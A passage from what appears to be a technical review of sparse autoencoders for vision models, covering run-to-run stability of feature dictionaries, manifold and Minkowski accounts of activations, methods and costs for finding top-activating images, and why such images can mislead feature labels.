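| ReLU | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 | 128.0 |
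| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

Convex NMF, an older factorisation method, is stable but reconstructs poorly. The relaxed archetypal autoencoder agrees between runs as well as convex NMF does, and explains almost as much variance as TopK. However, the last two columns show that some of its features are near-copies of one another and that its stable rank is 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK. Stable rank is roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of the dictionary's weight. Directions crowded into a small part of the space are easier to match between runs.

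Initialization may also contribute to the agreement. In the published pseudocode, $S$ begins as an identity matrix, so each feature starts at the centroid with the same index. Runs that share a set of centroids therefore start from the same dictionary, whatever their seed. The agreement score can't separate this effect from that of the constraint.

Two tests that don't measure stability also favour the archetypal method. One measured the overlap between each class direction in a classifier's final layer and the closest feature. For a vision transformer and 32,000 features, the average was 0.29 with TopK and 0.50 with the relaxed archetypal version. The other used collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a feature that was active exactly when the object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed version reached 94% accuracy and TopK 81%. The TopK result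 is weaker than it looks, because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the set.

Training takes more compute because $S$ has a weight for every pair of feature and centroid. With 3,840 features and 32,000 centroids, that is 123 million weights, compared with 2.9 million for an ordinary dictionary of the same size. After training, one multiplication gives $D$, and $S$ is no longer needed. Training may also be less reliable. Choi and colleagues tried to include the archetypal autoencoder in their comparison but left it out because they found no setting that trained stably.

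### The 32,000-feature DINOv2 dictionary

*Into the Rabbit Hull* applies the archetypal method at full scale to DINOv2. Its dictionary explains over 88% of the variance with eight active features per token. Fel and colleagues summarised the activations from about 1.4 million ImageNet images, with augmentation, as 128,000 centroids, then trained for 50 epochs using a single-layer encoder and BatchTopK.

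At this size, $S$ has about 4.1 billion entries, 167 times as many as the dictionary itself. As 4-byte numbers they take up 16 GB, and Adam's running averages and the gradient bring the total to about 65 GB, unless the software stores only part of the matrix. Few groups could repeat such a run several times to check whether the results agree. The score of 0.927 doesn't establish how well runs of this size would agree, because it comes from a dictionary with a sixteenth as many features and 25 times as many active on each token.

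### Sparse coding in place of an encoder

Choi and colleagues take a different approach to stability. They leave the directions free and improve the estimates of feature strengths that training relies on. An ordinary encoder computes all strengths in one pass, and any errors it makes affect how the dictionary changes. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the strengths that solve

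$$\min_{z \geq 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - zD - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A training step has three parts:

1. Run 30 iterations of FISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, to find which features are active.
2. Keep those features and refit their strengths without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. Hold the strengths fixed and update the dictionary, with a penalty on features that are active on the same token and have very similar directions.

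In synthetic tests, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with large dictionaries and many rare features, where ordinary autoencoders failed. Recomputing the strengths for a fixed, trained TopK dictionary brought them closer to the true strengths only if the dictionary was already good.

The vision experiments used CLS and patch tokens from the second-to-last layers of CLIP and DINOv2 for training, with one pass over ImageNet and three seeds. The table shows averages over nine combinations of width and sparsity. "Strengths" is the correlation between the strengths of matched features on the same tokens.

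| Method | CLIP directions | CLIP strengths | DINOv2 directions | DINOv2 strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The improvement is clearer for strengths than for directions, where the best of the six competing methods came within 5% of ConSDL on CLIP and within 2% on DINOv2. This DINOv2 model has no registers, so a dominant direction may also affect its scores. The nested groups in Matryoshka dictionaries are meant to prevent absorption, but these dictionaries have low agreement between runs, so a researcher may have to choose between a general feature without gaps and one that appears again in the next run.

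ConSDL's advantage grows with dictionary size. At 12,288 features on CLIP, agreement was 0.78 for ConSDL and 0.56 for TopK, and about 9,000 ConSDL features recurred across runs with a similarity above 0.7. Some of these make finer distinctions. A ReLU dictionary had one broad feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five related ones for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

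Duplicate features can make agreement look better than it is. Without the penalty on similar directions, the agreement score for CLIP rose to 0.85, but thousands of features were near-copies. Removing the duplicates, which made up 41% of the dictionary, brought the score back to 0.78. Reports of agreement should therefore include a count of duplicates, including for archetypal dictionaries, which also contain near-copies.

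ConSDL is much slower than TopK. At the largest width on CLIP, it took about ten times as long per token to train and 23 times as long to encode new activations. Encoding all of ImageNet would take about 34 minutes on an H100 GPU, compared with a minute and a half for TopK, excluding the time to run the vision model. That is manageable for ImageNet but becomes a burden when searching a much larger collection for top images.

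### Does a single right dictionary exist?

ConSDL's scores on real activations are lower than its near-perfect scores on synthetic data. Better training might close the gap. But the activations may have no unique decomposition into directions, in which case runs would disagree even with perfect training.

The geometry of the 32,000-feature dictionary gives some reason to suspect this. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al.) compared the dictionary's directions with random ones and with an arrangement that keeps them as far apart as possible. The learned directions overlapped more than either and were concentrated in relatively few dimensions. Some formed tight clusters, which conflicts with the near-orthogonality that the linear representation hypothesis requires. Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as the features for white and black shirts. Three features indicated whether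 a token was on the left, right or bottom of the image, and they were active across the entire dataset, which conflicts with sparsity.

Part of this geometry may come from the autoencoder. The smaller archetypal dictionary was far more crowded than a TopK dictionary for the same vision model, so the clusters could come from building directions out of averages. Opposite pairs are also unsurprising, because feature strengths can't be negative and an autoencoder therefore needs two features to represent both ends of one axis. Fel and colleagues mention that squared error could be another cause, since it rewards placing more features where the activations vary most.

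Their analysis of the tokens themselves avoids this problem because it uses no dictionary. Within a single image, the patch tokens of DINOv2 lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface, with transitions that often follow the outlines of objects. Position explains only part of this smoothness. A linear decoder can read a token's exact position up to layer 8, after which the positional information shrinks to a two-dimensional sheet. The smoothness remains when the researchers remove the positional information.

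### The Minkowski hypothesis

To account for these findings, Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of mixtures. Each mixture blends a few landmark points, called archetypes, from one group. A token might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. Formally,

$$a = \sum_{i \in G} z_i A_i, \qquad z_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

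where $G$ is the small set of active groups, $A_i$ contains the archetypes of group $i$ and $z_i$ their shares. The name comes from the Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each of several shapes. In the linear picture, a feature's strength has no upper limit. Here the shares in a group add up to one, so a token that becomes more "rabbit" must become less of some other animal.

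The transformer's design partly supports the idea. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to one, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. This produces exactly the proposed structure, but only in a single attention layer's output. The residual stream also contains the outputs of the MLPs and of earlier layers.

The researchers call their empirical evidence preliminary, and a linear account can explain some of it. They found that a straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, whereas a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. Sparse features would produce much the same result. If two tokens have eight active features each and share none, the point halfway between them has sixteen at half strength, which is unlike a normal token. In another test, ten archetypes specific to each image reconstructed that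 image's tokens as well as the autoencoder did, but the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all images.

If the hypothesis is right, one layer's activations aren't enough to identify the parts that make them up. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues prove that the problem is general and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

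### Concepts as curved surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examine concepts that vary continuously, such as colour or temperature. A model may represent such a concept as a curve or curved surface, called a manifold, and an autoencoder can then handle it in three ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of features spans the space around the manifold, and their changing strengths give the position on it.
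- Shattering: each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, as if one feature stood for red, the next for orange and so on.
- Dilution: many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, too few active features led to shattering, too many led to dilution, and an intermediate number led to capture. Five kinds of autoencoder trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. For calendar years, many features each responded to one final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

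A colour circle has no natural starting point, so two runs can divide it at different points and reconstruct it equally well, but with different features. In the simplest case, this effect is too small to account for the scores. If eight features are equally spaced around a flat circle, the largest possible offset between two runs is 22.5 degrees, which still gives a cosine similarity of 0.92. With four features, the similarity at the largest offset is 0.71. An average near 0.5 would require manifolds with more dimensions, very coarse divisions or some additional cause.

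Widening a dictionary can keep lowering an autoencoder's error without finding any new concept, because the extra features may only divide the same manifold, such as the colour circle, more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study how reconstruction scales when features form manifolds in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The sparsity rule also matters. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of autoencoder assumes a particular geometry for concepts, which affects which ones it can detect.

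### What a defender of linear features can reply

The best evidence in defence of the linear assumption comes from ConSDL, which keeps that assumption and mainly changes how training estimates feature strengths. On the widest CLIP dictionaries, it raised agreement between training runs to 0.78, from 0.56 with TopK. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from training rather than from the shape of the activations. Bhalla and colleagues' evidence for manifolds in real models comes from a language model, and nobody has yet shown that dilution explains unstable features in vision.

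A defender can also give up near-orthogonality and still claim that activations are sums of directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* separates this claim from the claim that a single linear step can read out each direction. The first can hold when the second fails, and matching pursuit dictionaries, which contain many similar directions, reconstruct vision activations well. The manifold picture also includes linear directions as the special case where each manifold is a straight ray. Object categories may fit this case better than hue or position does.

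Labels can be useful even when training runs produce different dictionaries. If two runs separate red from orange at different points, the label "orange" can still correctly describe the images that activate a feature. But the label can't show that the model has a separate concept of orange, or how many colour concepts it has. To support such claims, a researcher needs at least a few runs with different seeds, and should check which features recur and whether related ones make more sense as a group.

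## Finding the images that activate each feature most

Finding the top images for every feature takes one pass over a dataset. The results depend on choices such as how to turn the hundreds of patch activations in each image into one score.

### The search step by step

Neither the vision model nor the autoencoder changes during the search, which runs as follows:

1. Go through the images in a fixed order, without random crops, so that an image number and a patch position always lead back to the same pixels.
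2. Compute the activations at the layer the autoencoder was trained on, with the same centring and rescaling as in training.
3. Encode them to get each feature's strength at every token.
4. Reduce these strengths to one score per feature and image.
5. Add the new scores to each feature's running list and keep the $n$ highest.

In pseudocode, with $c$ features, $T$ tokens per image and batches of $B$ images:

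```
best_score = zeros(c, n)
best_image = full(c, n, -1)

for images, ids in dataset:                   # fixed order
    a = vision_model(images, layer)           # B x T x d
    z = encode(a)                             # B x T x c
    s = reduce(z, over="tokens")              # B x c
    scores = join(best_score, transpose(s))   # c x (n + B)
    labels = join(best_image, repeat(ids, c)) # c x (n + B)
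    keep = positions_of_top(scores, n)
    best_score = take(scores, keep)
    best_image = take(labels, keep)

discard entries with score 0
```

An image outside the best $n$ so far can't be among the best $n$ overall, so the running list gives the same result as sorting all the scores at the end. Several machines can also search separate parts of the dataset and merge their lists.

A BatchTopK autoencoder should use its fixed threshold here. Delisle and Tan recalculated the threshold for every test batch in their vision experiments, which works for measuring average error but not for ranking images.

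### From patches to one score

For one feature and one image, let $z_j$ be the strength at token $j$. There are three common reductions:

$$s_{max} = \max_j z_j, \qquad s_{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} z_j, \qquad s_{count} = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[z_j > \tau]$$

The third counts the tokens on which the strength exceeds a small threshold $\tau$. The choice matters a lot. Suppose a feature responds to bees, each image has 256 patches, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

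| Image | Active patches | Strength on each | Maximum | Mean | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small bee on a flower | 2 | 10 | **10** | 0.08 | 2 |
| B: blurred meadow, no bee | 256 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | **256** |
| C: close-up of a bee | 40 | 3 | 3 | **0.47** | 40 |

Each reduction ranks a different image first. The maximum ranks image A first because of its small bright spot, while the mean ranks A below even the meadow. The mean equals the share of active patches times their average strength, so it favours large objects and textures. The count ranks the meadow first because it ignores how far activations exceed the threshold. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the meadow's count would fall to zero and the close-up would rank first.

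*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean as the typical choice. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) also used it to choose top images for a CLIP dictionary of 49,152 features in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. They used the count to list the features present in an image, and added up the counts to describe whole classes and datasets.

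The saev software uses a method closer to taking the maximum. According to OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, the software records the 128 patches that activate each feature most and keeps the unique images among them, so the number of images varies. If a bee typically covers 20 strongly active patches, the 128 patches may come from only six or seven photographs. Taking the maximum within each image first avoids this.

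An autoencoder trained only on CLS tokens needs no reduction across tokens, because each image has one activation strength per feature. With a dictionary trained on all tokens, leaving the CLS and register tokens out of the search can make working features look dead. For example, a search over only the 256 patch tokens would return no images for the register-only features in Fel and colleagues' dictionary.

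### Memory and computation

The 32,000-feature DINOv2 dictionary, with eight active features on each of 261 tokens, is a convenient example. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a researcher could keep any of the following:

| What to keep | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every feature and image | 32,000 × 1.28 million × 2 bytes | 82 GB |
| The active features of every token | 1.28 million × 261 × 8 × 6 bytes | 16 GB |
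| The top 100 images per feature | 32,000 × 100 × 8 bytes | 26 MB |

The full table uses 2 bytes per score. The sparse codes use 2 bytes for each strength and 4 for the feature's number. Using 2 bytes for the number would be enough for 32,000 features and would reduce the total to about 11 GB. BatchTopK also needs a count of active features for each token, which adds about 0.3 GB. Each entry in the top-100 list has a 4-byte image number and a 4-byte score.

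The 16 GB option is the most flexible because it keeps the position of every activation, so a researcher can switch from the mean to the maximum or draw a heatmap without running the vision model again. The full table is larger but contains no positions. Both options let a researcher examine weaker activations later, which is useful because the top images alone can show only part of what a feature responds to. The 26 MB list fixes the reduction and the number of images in advance. Saving a 16 by 16 map with each of its 3.2 million entries, at 2 bytes per patch, would add 1.6 GB.

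Sparse codes save space only if few features are active per patch. Joseph and colleagues studied a CLIP model with 49 patches per image, and 500 active features per patch is within the range they found. At that number and 6 bytes per active feature, the codes for ImageNet would take about 190 GB. A full table of image scores would take 126 GB for a dictionary 64 times as wide as the model's activations, one of the sizes they trained.

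Memory also limits the batch size during the search. The dense array $z$ for 64 images has 64 × 261 × 32,000 entries and takes about 1.1 GB at 2 bytes per entry. Storing it for the whole dataset would take 21 TB, so the program should reduce each batch's array and then discard it.

The supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* estimates the number of arithmetic operations for the pass as

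$$2\,N\,T\,(P_{model} + P_{enc})$$

where $N$ is the number of images, and $P_{model}$ and $P_{enc}$ are the numbers of weights in the vision model and the encoder. Sorting the scores adds little. DINOv2-B has about 86 million weights and the encoder about 25 million, so a pass over ImageNet takes roughly $7.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or 35 minutes at the peak rate of an RTX 3090. The vision encoder of Gemma 3 has 400 million weights and produces 4,096 tokens per image, which makes the same pass more than 50 times as expensive. If the activations are already on disk, the vision model doesn't have to run at all, and the search can read the files in sequence.

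### Heatmaps and crops

A top image often contains many things, and a heatmap helps to narrow down which of them activates the feature. The software colours each patch by how strongly the feature activates there and lays the result over the image. For DINOv2-B at its usual resolution, the map has only 16 by 16 cells, so its edges are coarse. All of a feature's images should share one colour scale. Otherwise, a barely active patch in the hundredth image looks as intense as the strongest patch in the first.

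A crop shows only the area around the strongest patch, which makes small details visible but removes the surroundings. A mask keeps the image's layout but hides the patches where the feature is inactive. Lim and colleagues use a soft mask, multiplying the pixels of each patch by the feature's strength in that patch.

The way images are displayed can change how people or models interpret a feature. Ferrando and colleagues had a vision-language model describe features from their five top images, shown with either heatmaps or masks. They inspected the 300 features for which this method and another labelling method differed most on one score. In Gemma 3's vision encoder, the descriptions named an animal instead of the background for 125 of these features with heatmaps, but for only 23 with masks. Selecting features this way exaggerates how common the mistake is, but the comparison suggests that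 a colour overlay may not be enough to draw attention away from an animal in the foreground. However, descriptions based on heatmaps were better than those based on masks at predicting which newly generated images would activate the feature.

### Why the bright patch may not be the cause

A heatmap shows where a feature is active, but the image content that activates it may be elsewhere. Attention mixes information between tokens, so a feature can be active on a patch of floor because of an object on the other side of the image.

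Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair" that was most active on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back through the model and found that it depended on spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature responded only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. A crop around the most active patch would have left out both the pills and the face.

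Their method starts from a feature's activation at one token and works backwards through the encoder and the vision model to score how much each input patch contributed. The resulting map is called the feature's effective receptive field. To test it, they started with a blank image, inserted patches from the original in ranked order, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned much faster when they ranked patches by contribution than when they ranked them by activation. Ranking by contribution did slightly better even for features that were active on the object itself. A few patches on a blank background are an unusual input for CLIP, but both rankings were tested under the same conditions.

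Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer of a 24-layer CLIP model to see how often a feature's strongest patches didn't match its effective receptive field. Mismatches were rare before layer 9, and the few features that had them were active only on the CLS token. The share of mismatched features peaked at about 14% in layer 22, one of the layers that autoencoder work uses most. These included features for abstract ideas such as "three" or "knight in armour". The 14% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points because it comes from 100 features, and the researchers judged the matches by eye.

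The problem is more systematic in DINOv2. For many ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues found an "Elsewhere" feature among the most important ones for classification. The one for rabbits is active everywhere in the image except on the rabbit, and it stops activating when they remove the rabbit. Its heatmap highlights grass and sky, so it looks like a background feature, but their masking map, which shows which parts of the image the feature needs, highlights the rabbit. In a later blog post, they warn that activation maps can mislead in transformers because information travels long distances between tokens.

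A responsibility map takes one forward and one backward pass for each feature and image. Mapping all 3.2 million entries in the top-100 lists takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations on DINOv2-B, roughly six times as many as the search. This is feasible for a base-sized model, and mapping only the top five images per feature would reduce the number of operations by a factor of 20.

### Choosing and cleaning the images

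The top-activating images can come from the training set, held-out images, or both. The training set helps with rare features because it is usually the largest collection available, but images used to choose a label can't also test it independently. Ferrando and colleagues therefore set aside ImageNet's 50,000 test images for evaluation. Gu and colleagues ran their trained autoencoder over both the training and validation images, in order.

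The images can also come from a different dataset than the one used for training. Lim and colleagues trained only on ImageNet and found that their features retrieved the same concepts from more specialised collections, provided the concept was present there. When it was absent, the search still returned images, but the activations were weak or the images had no clear theme. A list of top images should therefore include the activation values, since the ranking doesn't show whether even the first image activated the feature strongly.

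**Rare features.** A feature has to be active on at least one in 12,800 images in ImageNet's training set to fill a list of its top 100 images. A feature that rare would be active on about four images in a set of 50,000. If a feature is active on only 100 images, its list includes even its weakest activations, so the later images may have little to do with the first.

The OSU NLP Group recommends filtering features by frequency and strength to find those that are strong but fairly infrequent. Lim and colleagues found two large groups of features in their CLIP dictionary, one rare and weak, the other frequent and strong. Many features in the first group were uninterpretable, with top images from a wide mix of classes, while the second group contained more interpretable features. The two teams differ on frequency but agree that weak features are poor candidates. Filtering out rare features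 could also remove real concepts that are uncommon in the dataset.

Very common features need a different display. The three position features in Fel and colleagues' dictionary are active throughout the dataset, so their top 100 images are not very informative. A heatmap averaged over all images shows where each feature is active, for example only on the left. Keeping a running sum for every feature and token position during the search takes only 33 MB.

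Near-duplicate copies of a photograph get almost the same score, so they enter the list together. If a web collection contains 30 resized copies of a product photograph, they can fill the first 30 places and make a broad feature look like a detector for that product. Removing repeated image numbers, as saev does, doesn't catch these copies because each has its own number.

One way to remove near-duplicates is to keep a longer list, perhaps 200 images, and compare the vision model's final image vectors for every pair. If two vectors are nearly identical, only the higher-scoring image stays. This takes about 20,000 comparisons per feature, which is negligible compared with the search. The list should still include a count of the dropped images, because a feature for a particular logo or web-page banner may really respond to near-identical pictures.

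When images are ranked by their maximum patch activation, patches with unusually long vectors can dominate the results. In DINOv2-B without registers, the longest patch vector is 57 times the median length. A detector whose direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with that vector receives a signal of 5.7 median lengths, more than an ordinary patch could produce with perfect alignment. Unless the encoder's offset cancels this signal, the top images are those with the largest outliers. Ranking by mean activation reduces the effect of a single outlier but doesn't remove it. Delisle and Tan flagged patches with vectors more than ten times the median length, and the same rule can exclude these patches from the search if their positions aren't of interest.

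**Unsafe and private images.** A search for top images sorts a collection by content, so it can gather disturbing pictures that were scattered among millions of others. Researchers found features for nudity and injury in early dictionaries for CLIP-like models and left those examples out of their write-ups. Web-scale collections carry a greater risk. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B, and the organisers withdrew the collection to remove those links. A feature for one person's face would also gather that person's photographs. Filtering has to happen before anyone opens the results, and a public browser may need a safer image set than the one used for training.

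### Public browsers and released code

The largest public browser for a single vision dictionary is probably the Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025), which covers the 32,000 DINOv2 features. Its main view is a map with one point per feature. Larger points mark features that are active more often and more strongly, and lines connect features that regularly occur together. Clicking on a point shows example images with heatmaps. The CLS and register tokens appear below the patch grid, so register-only features are visible too. The map is made with UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. It preserves which features are close neighbours, but distances across the map mean little.

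The project site of Stevens and colleagues has two demonstrations, one for classifying birds and one for dividing scenes into labelled regions. Both start from an image instead of a list of features. A visitor highlights some patches, such as those on a blue jay's wing, and the software encodes them and adds up each feature's strength across the patches. It then shows ImageNet examples for the features with the highest totals. This quickly shows what the model detected in a particular place, without a search through 24,576 features. Visitors can also change a feature's strength and see how the prediction changes. Lim and colleagues offer a similar demonstration for CLIP, in which visitors can switch the patch mask on and off.

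Other releases consist mainly of trained autoencoders and code. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* provides eight autoencoders for CLIP and shows the nine LAION images that most activate an example feature. Joseph and colleagues released autoencoders for a smaller CLIP model. *Prisma* (2025) is an open toolkit for recording activations from image and video transformers and training sparse autoencoders on them.

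A feature's top-activating images depend on the image collection searched. A feature that responds to printed text might have shop signs and packaging as its top images in ImageNet, but screenshots and advertisements in LAION.

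## What top images show and what they hide

If a feature's nine top images all contain shop signs, a researcher will probably label it "shop signs" or "printed text". This label is an inference, and it can look convincing even when one of the three assumptions behind it is false. The first is that the images that activate the feature most strongly resemble those that activate it weakly. The second is that the image collection is varied enough to separate rival explanations, such as the signs and the streets they hang in. The third is that what the researcher notices the images have in common is what activates the feature.

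### Nine images out of thousands

The 32,000-feature DINOv2 dictionary represents each token with about eight features, so over ImageNet's 334 million tokens the average feature is active about 83,500 times. A fairly common one might be active on 200,000 patches. A researcher who looks at nine images, and judges the feature by the strongest patch in each, has seen

$$\frac{9}{200{,}000} = 0.0045\%$$

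of its activity. Counting every active patch in those images helps only a little. With 20 active patches per image, the nine images contain 180 of the 200,000, or 0.09%.

A small sample can be informative if it is random. If a second meaning accounts for 10% of the images that activate a feature, a random sample of nine images has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of not including it, and a sample of 29 has less than a 5% chance. These odds don't apply to top images, which all come from the high end of the activation range. Even a meaning that accounts for 90% of the activating images can be missing from the top hundred if its activations are weaker.

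How unusual the top images are depends on the distribution of strengths. Suppose the 200,000 strengths fall off exponentially around an average of 1, so that about $200{,}000\,e^{-s}$ patches exceed strength $s$. The ninth-strongest patch, the weakest one shown, then has a strength of about 10, which is about 14 times the median of 0.7 for active patches. Real distributions differ from feature to feature, but a long tail of this kind is enough to make the top nine unusual.

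### Sampling across the range

Random sampling has the opposite weakness, since it can miss the rare images that activate a feature most strongly. For example, a feature might be active on 10,000 images, of which 200 show bees and activate it at strengths between 4 and 10, while 9,800 show yellow flowers and activate it at strengths below 4. The top hundred images all show bees, but a random sample of nine of the 10,000 images has an 83% chance of containing no bees. A researcher who divides the range from 0 to 10 into ten equal intervals and draws a few images from each will see flowers in the lowest four intervals and bees in the other six.

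In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) split the range between zero and each autoencoder feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals, then drew random examples from every interval to avoid the illusions that top examples can create.

Sampling images from each interval of a feature's activation range takes little extra work if the sparse codes are on disk. The search for top images already records each feature's maximum, which fixes the intervals. A second pass over the codes can then keep, say, five images per interval. It stores the first five it finds, and each later image, the $j$-th in its interval, replaces a random one of the five with probability $5/j$. Every image in the interval then has the same chance of selection. For 32,000 features, the result takes up about 13 MB.

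The samples can confirm a label, broaden it or show that it is wrong. A feature whose top images are dalmatians may respond to other dogs at half strength, so "dogs, especially dalmatians" would be a better label. Or it may respond to zebra crossings, which suggests that it detects a black-and-white pattern. Near the bottom of the activation range, the images may have no visible theme. Interference from superposition would produce some of these weak activations, though a JumpReLU autoencoder should have fewer of them than a ReLU one.

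Some evidence suggests that weak activations matter less to the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it. If vision autoencoders behave the same way, a label that fits only a feature's stronger activations may still cover most of what the feature does.

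That supports looking at strong activations, but nine images cover very few of them. If a vision neuron's strong activations made up the remaining 7.8% of ImageNet's DINOv2 tokens, there would be about 26 million. Strong activations can also have rare meanings. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

### What people can predict from top images

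Before vision autoencoders existed, researchers tested whether top images help people predict what a unit of a vision model will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants up to nine images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and as many that activated it least. The participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more.

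Participants were right 92% of the time when the reference images were natural photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic. The natural photographs were meant only as a baseline for the synthetic images, which an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for natural images and 65% for synthetic ones.

Guessing alone would give 50% accuracy. If participants knew the answer in a share $\kappa$ of trials and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be $\kappa + (1-\kappa)/2$. Under this simple model, participants knew the answer in 84% of trials when shown nine natural images and in 46% when shown one. This is good evidence that several top images are much more informative than one.

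A rough idea of the unit's meaning was often enough for this task, because one of the two new photographs activated the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. Someone who mistook a "yellow flowers and bees" unit for a bee detector would still pick a photograph of a bee over one of a lorry. In a follow-up, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also used less extreme photographs, and accuracy dropped.

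That study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine vision models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and none of the newer models were more interpretable than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

Both experiments tested units of the vision models themselves, so their percentages don't carry over to autoencoder features. A sparse feature is zero on most images, so its "least activating" images are an arbitrary selection from those where it is off. Telling a strongly activating image from one of these may be even easier than the task in the two experiments. A harder test would use two images that both activate the feature, one strongly and one weakly.

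### When the collection supplies the meaning

A feature's top images can share a pattern because of the collection they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this effect in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found the sentences that most activated individual neurons in each of four text collections. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often shared a clear pattern, but its top sentences from another could share a different one. A researcher with only one collection would have had no reason to doubt a label based on the pattern found there.

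"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a small slice of possible English sentences, and partly to geometry. The sentences furthest along a direction in BERT's activation space tend to be close together, and therefore similar, even if the direction has no simple meaning. The illusion also appeared for linear combinations of neurons, which makes it relevant to autoencoders, whose features are also directions.

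The DINOv2 feature that was active on Brazilian photographs but whose top ImageNet images showed lamps may be an example of this in vision. A direct check is to compare the feature's top images from two different collections, such as ImageNet and a set of web images. If one set of top images suggests the label "lamps" and the other suggests "flags", neither label is reliable.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain cells. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang, one of the two lead researchers on *Into the Rabbit Hull*, warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can mislead, because people chose the test images using their own visual intuitions. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead used the cells' responses to guide a generative model that made the test images.

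The same thing could happen in an image model. If nearly all the pointed outlines in a collection belonged to cats and cars, a detector for pointed outlines would look like a detector for cats and cars.

### Gorton's missing curve detectors

The longest-running dispute about top images centres on a neuron of this kind, number 55 in 4e, a late layer of InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*), and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

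If superposition explains such neurons, an autoencoder should be able to separate their meanings. Gorton tried this on InceptionV1 in 2024, but only on five early layers, which do not include the cat and car neuron. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it has no attention, but it does have a grid of activation vectors like a transformer's patches. Gorton sampled vectors from 10 positions per ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show plain background. The autoencoders used an L1 penalty and had two to eight times as many features as the layer had dimensions.

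The clearest result involves curves. Earlier researchers had found a family of InceptionV1 neurons that each detect curves in a particular orientation, with gaps at some orientations. Gorton measured how the autoencoder's features responded to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. Because Gorton controlled these images, the result doesn't depend on which photographs ImageNet contains or how anyone interprets them.

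Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly through three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. To find out whether the autoencoder had failed to separate the curves in this third feature, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. The double-curve feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the single-curve features rose.

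This is consistent with the neuron combining two separate detectors. But a stronger penalty changes which decomposition the autoencoder learns, not InceptionV1 itself, so the trend alone can't show that the network represents the two curves separately. Gorton presents the results as early examples and makes no systematic claim about how often neurons split.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

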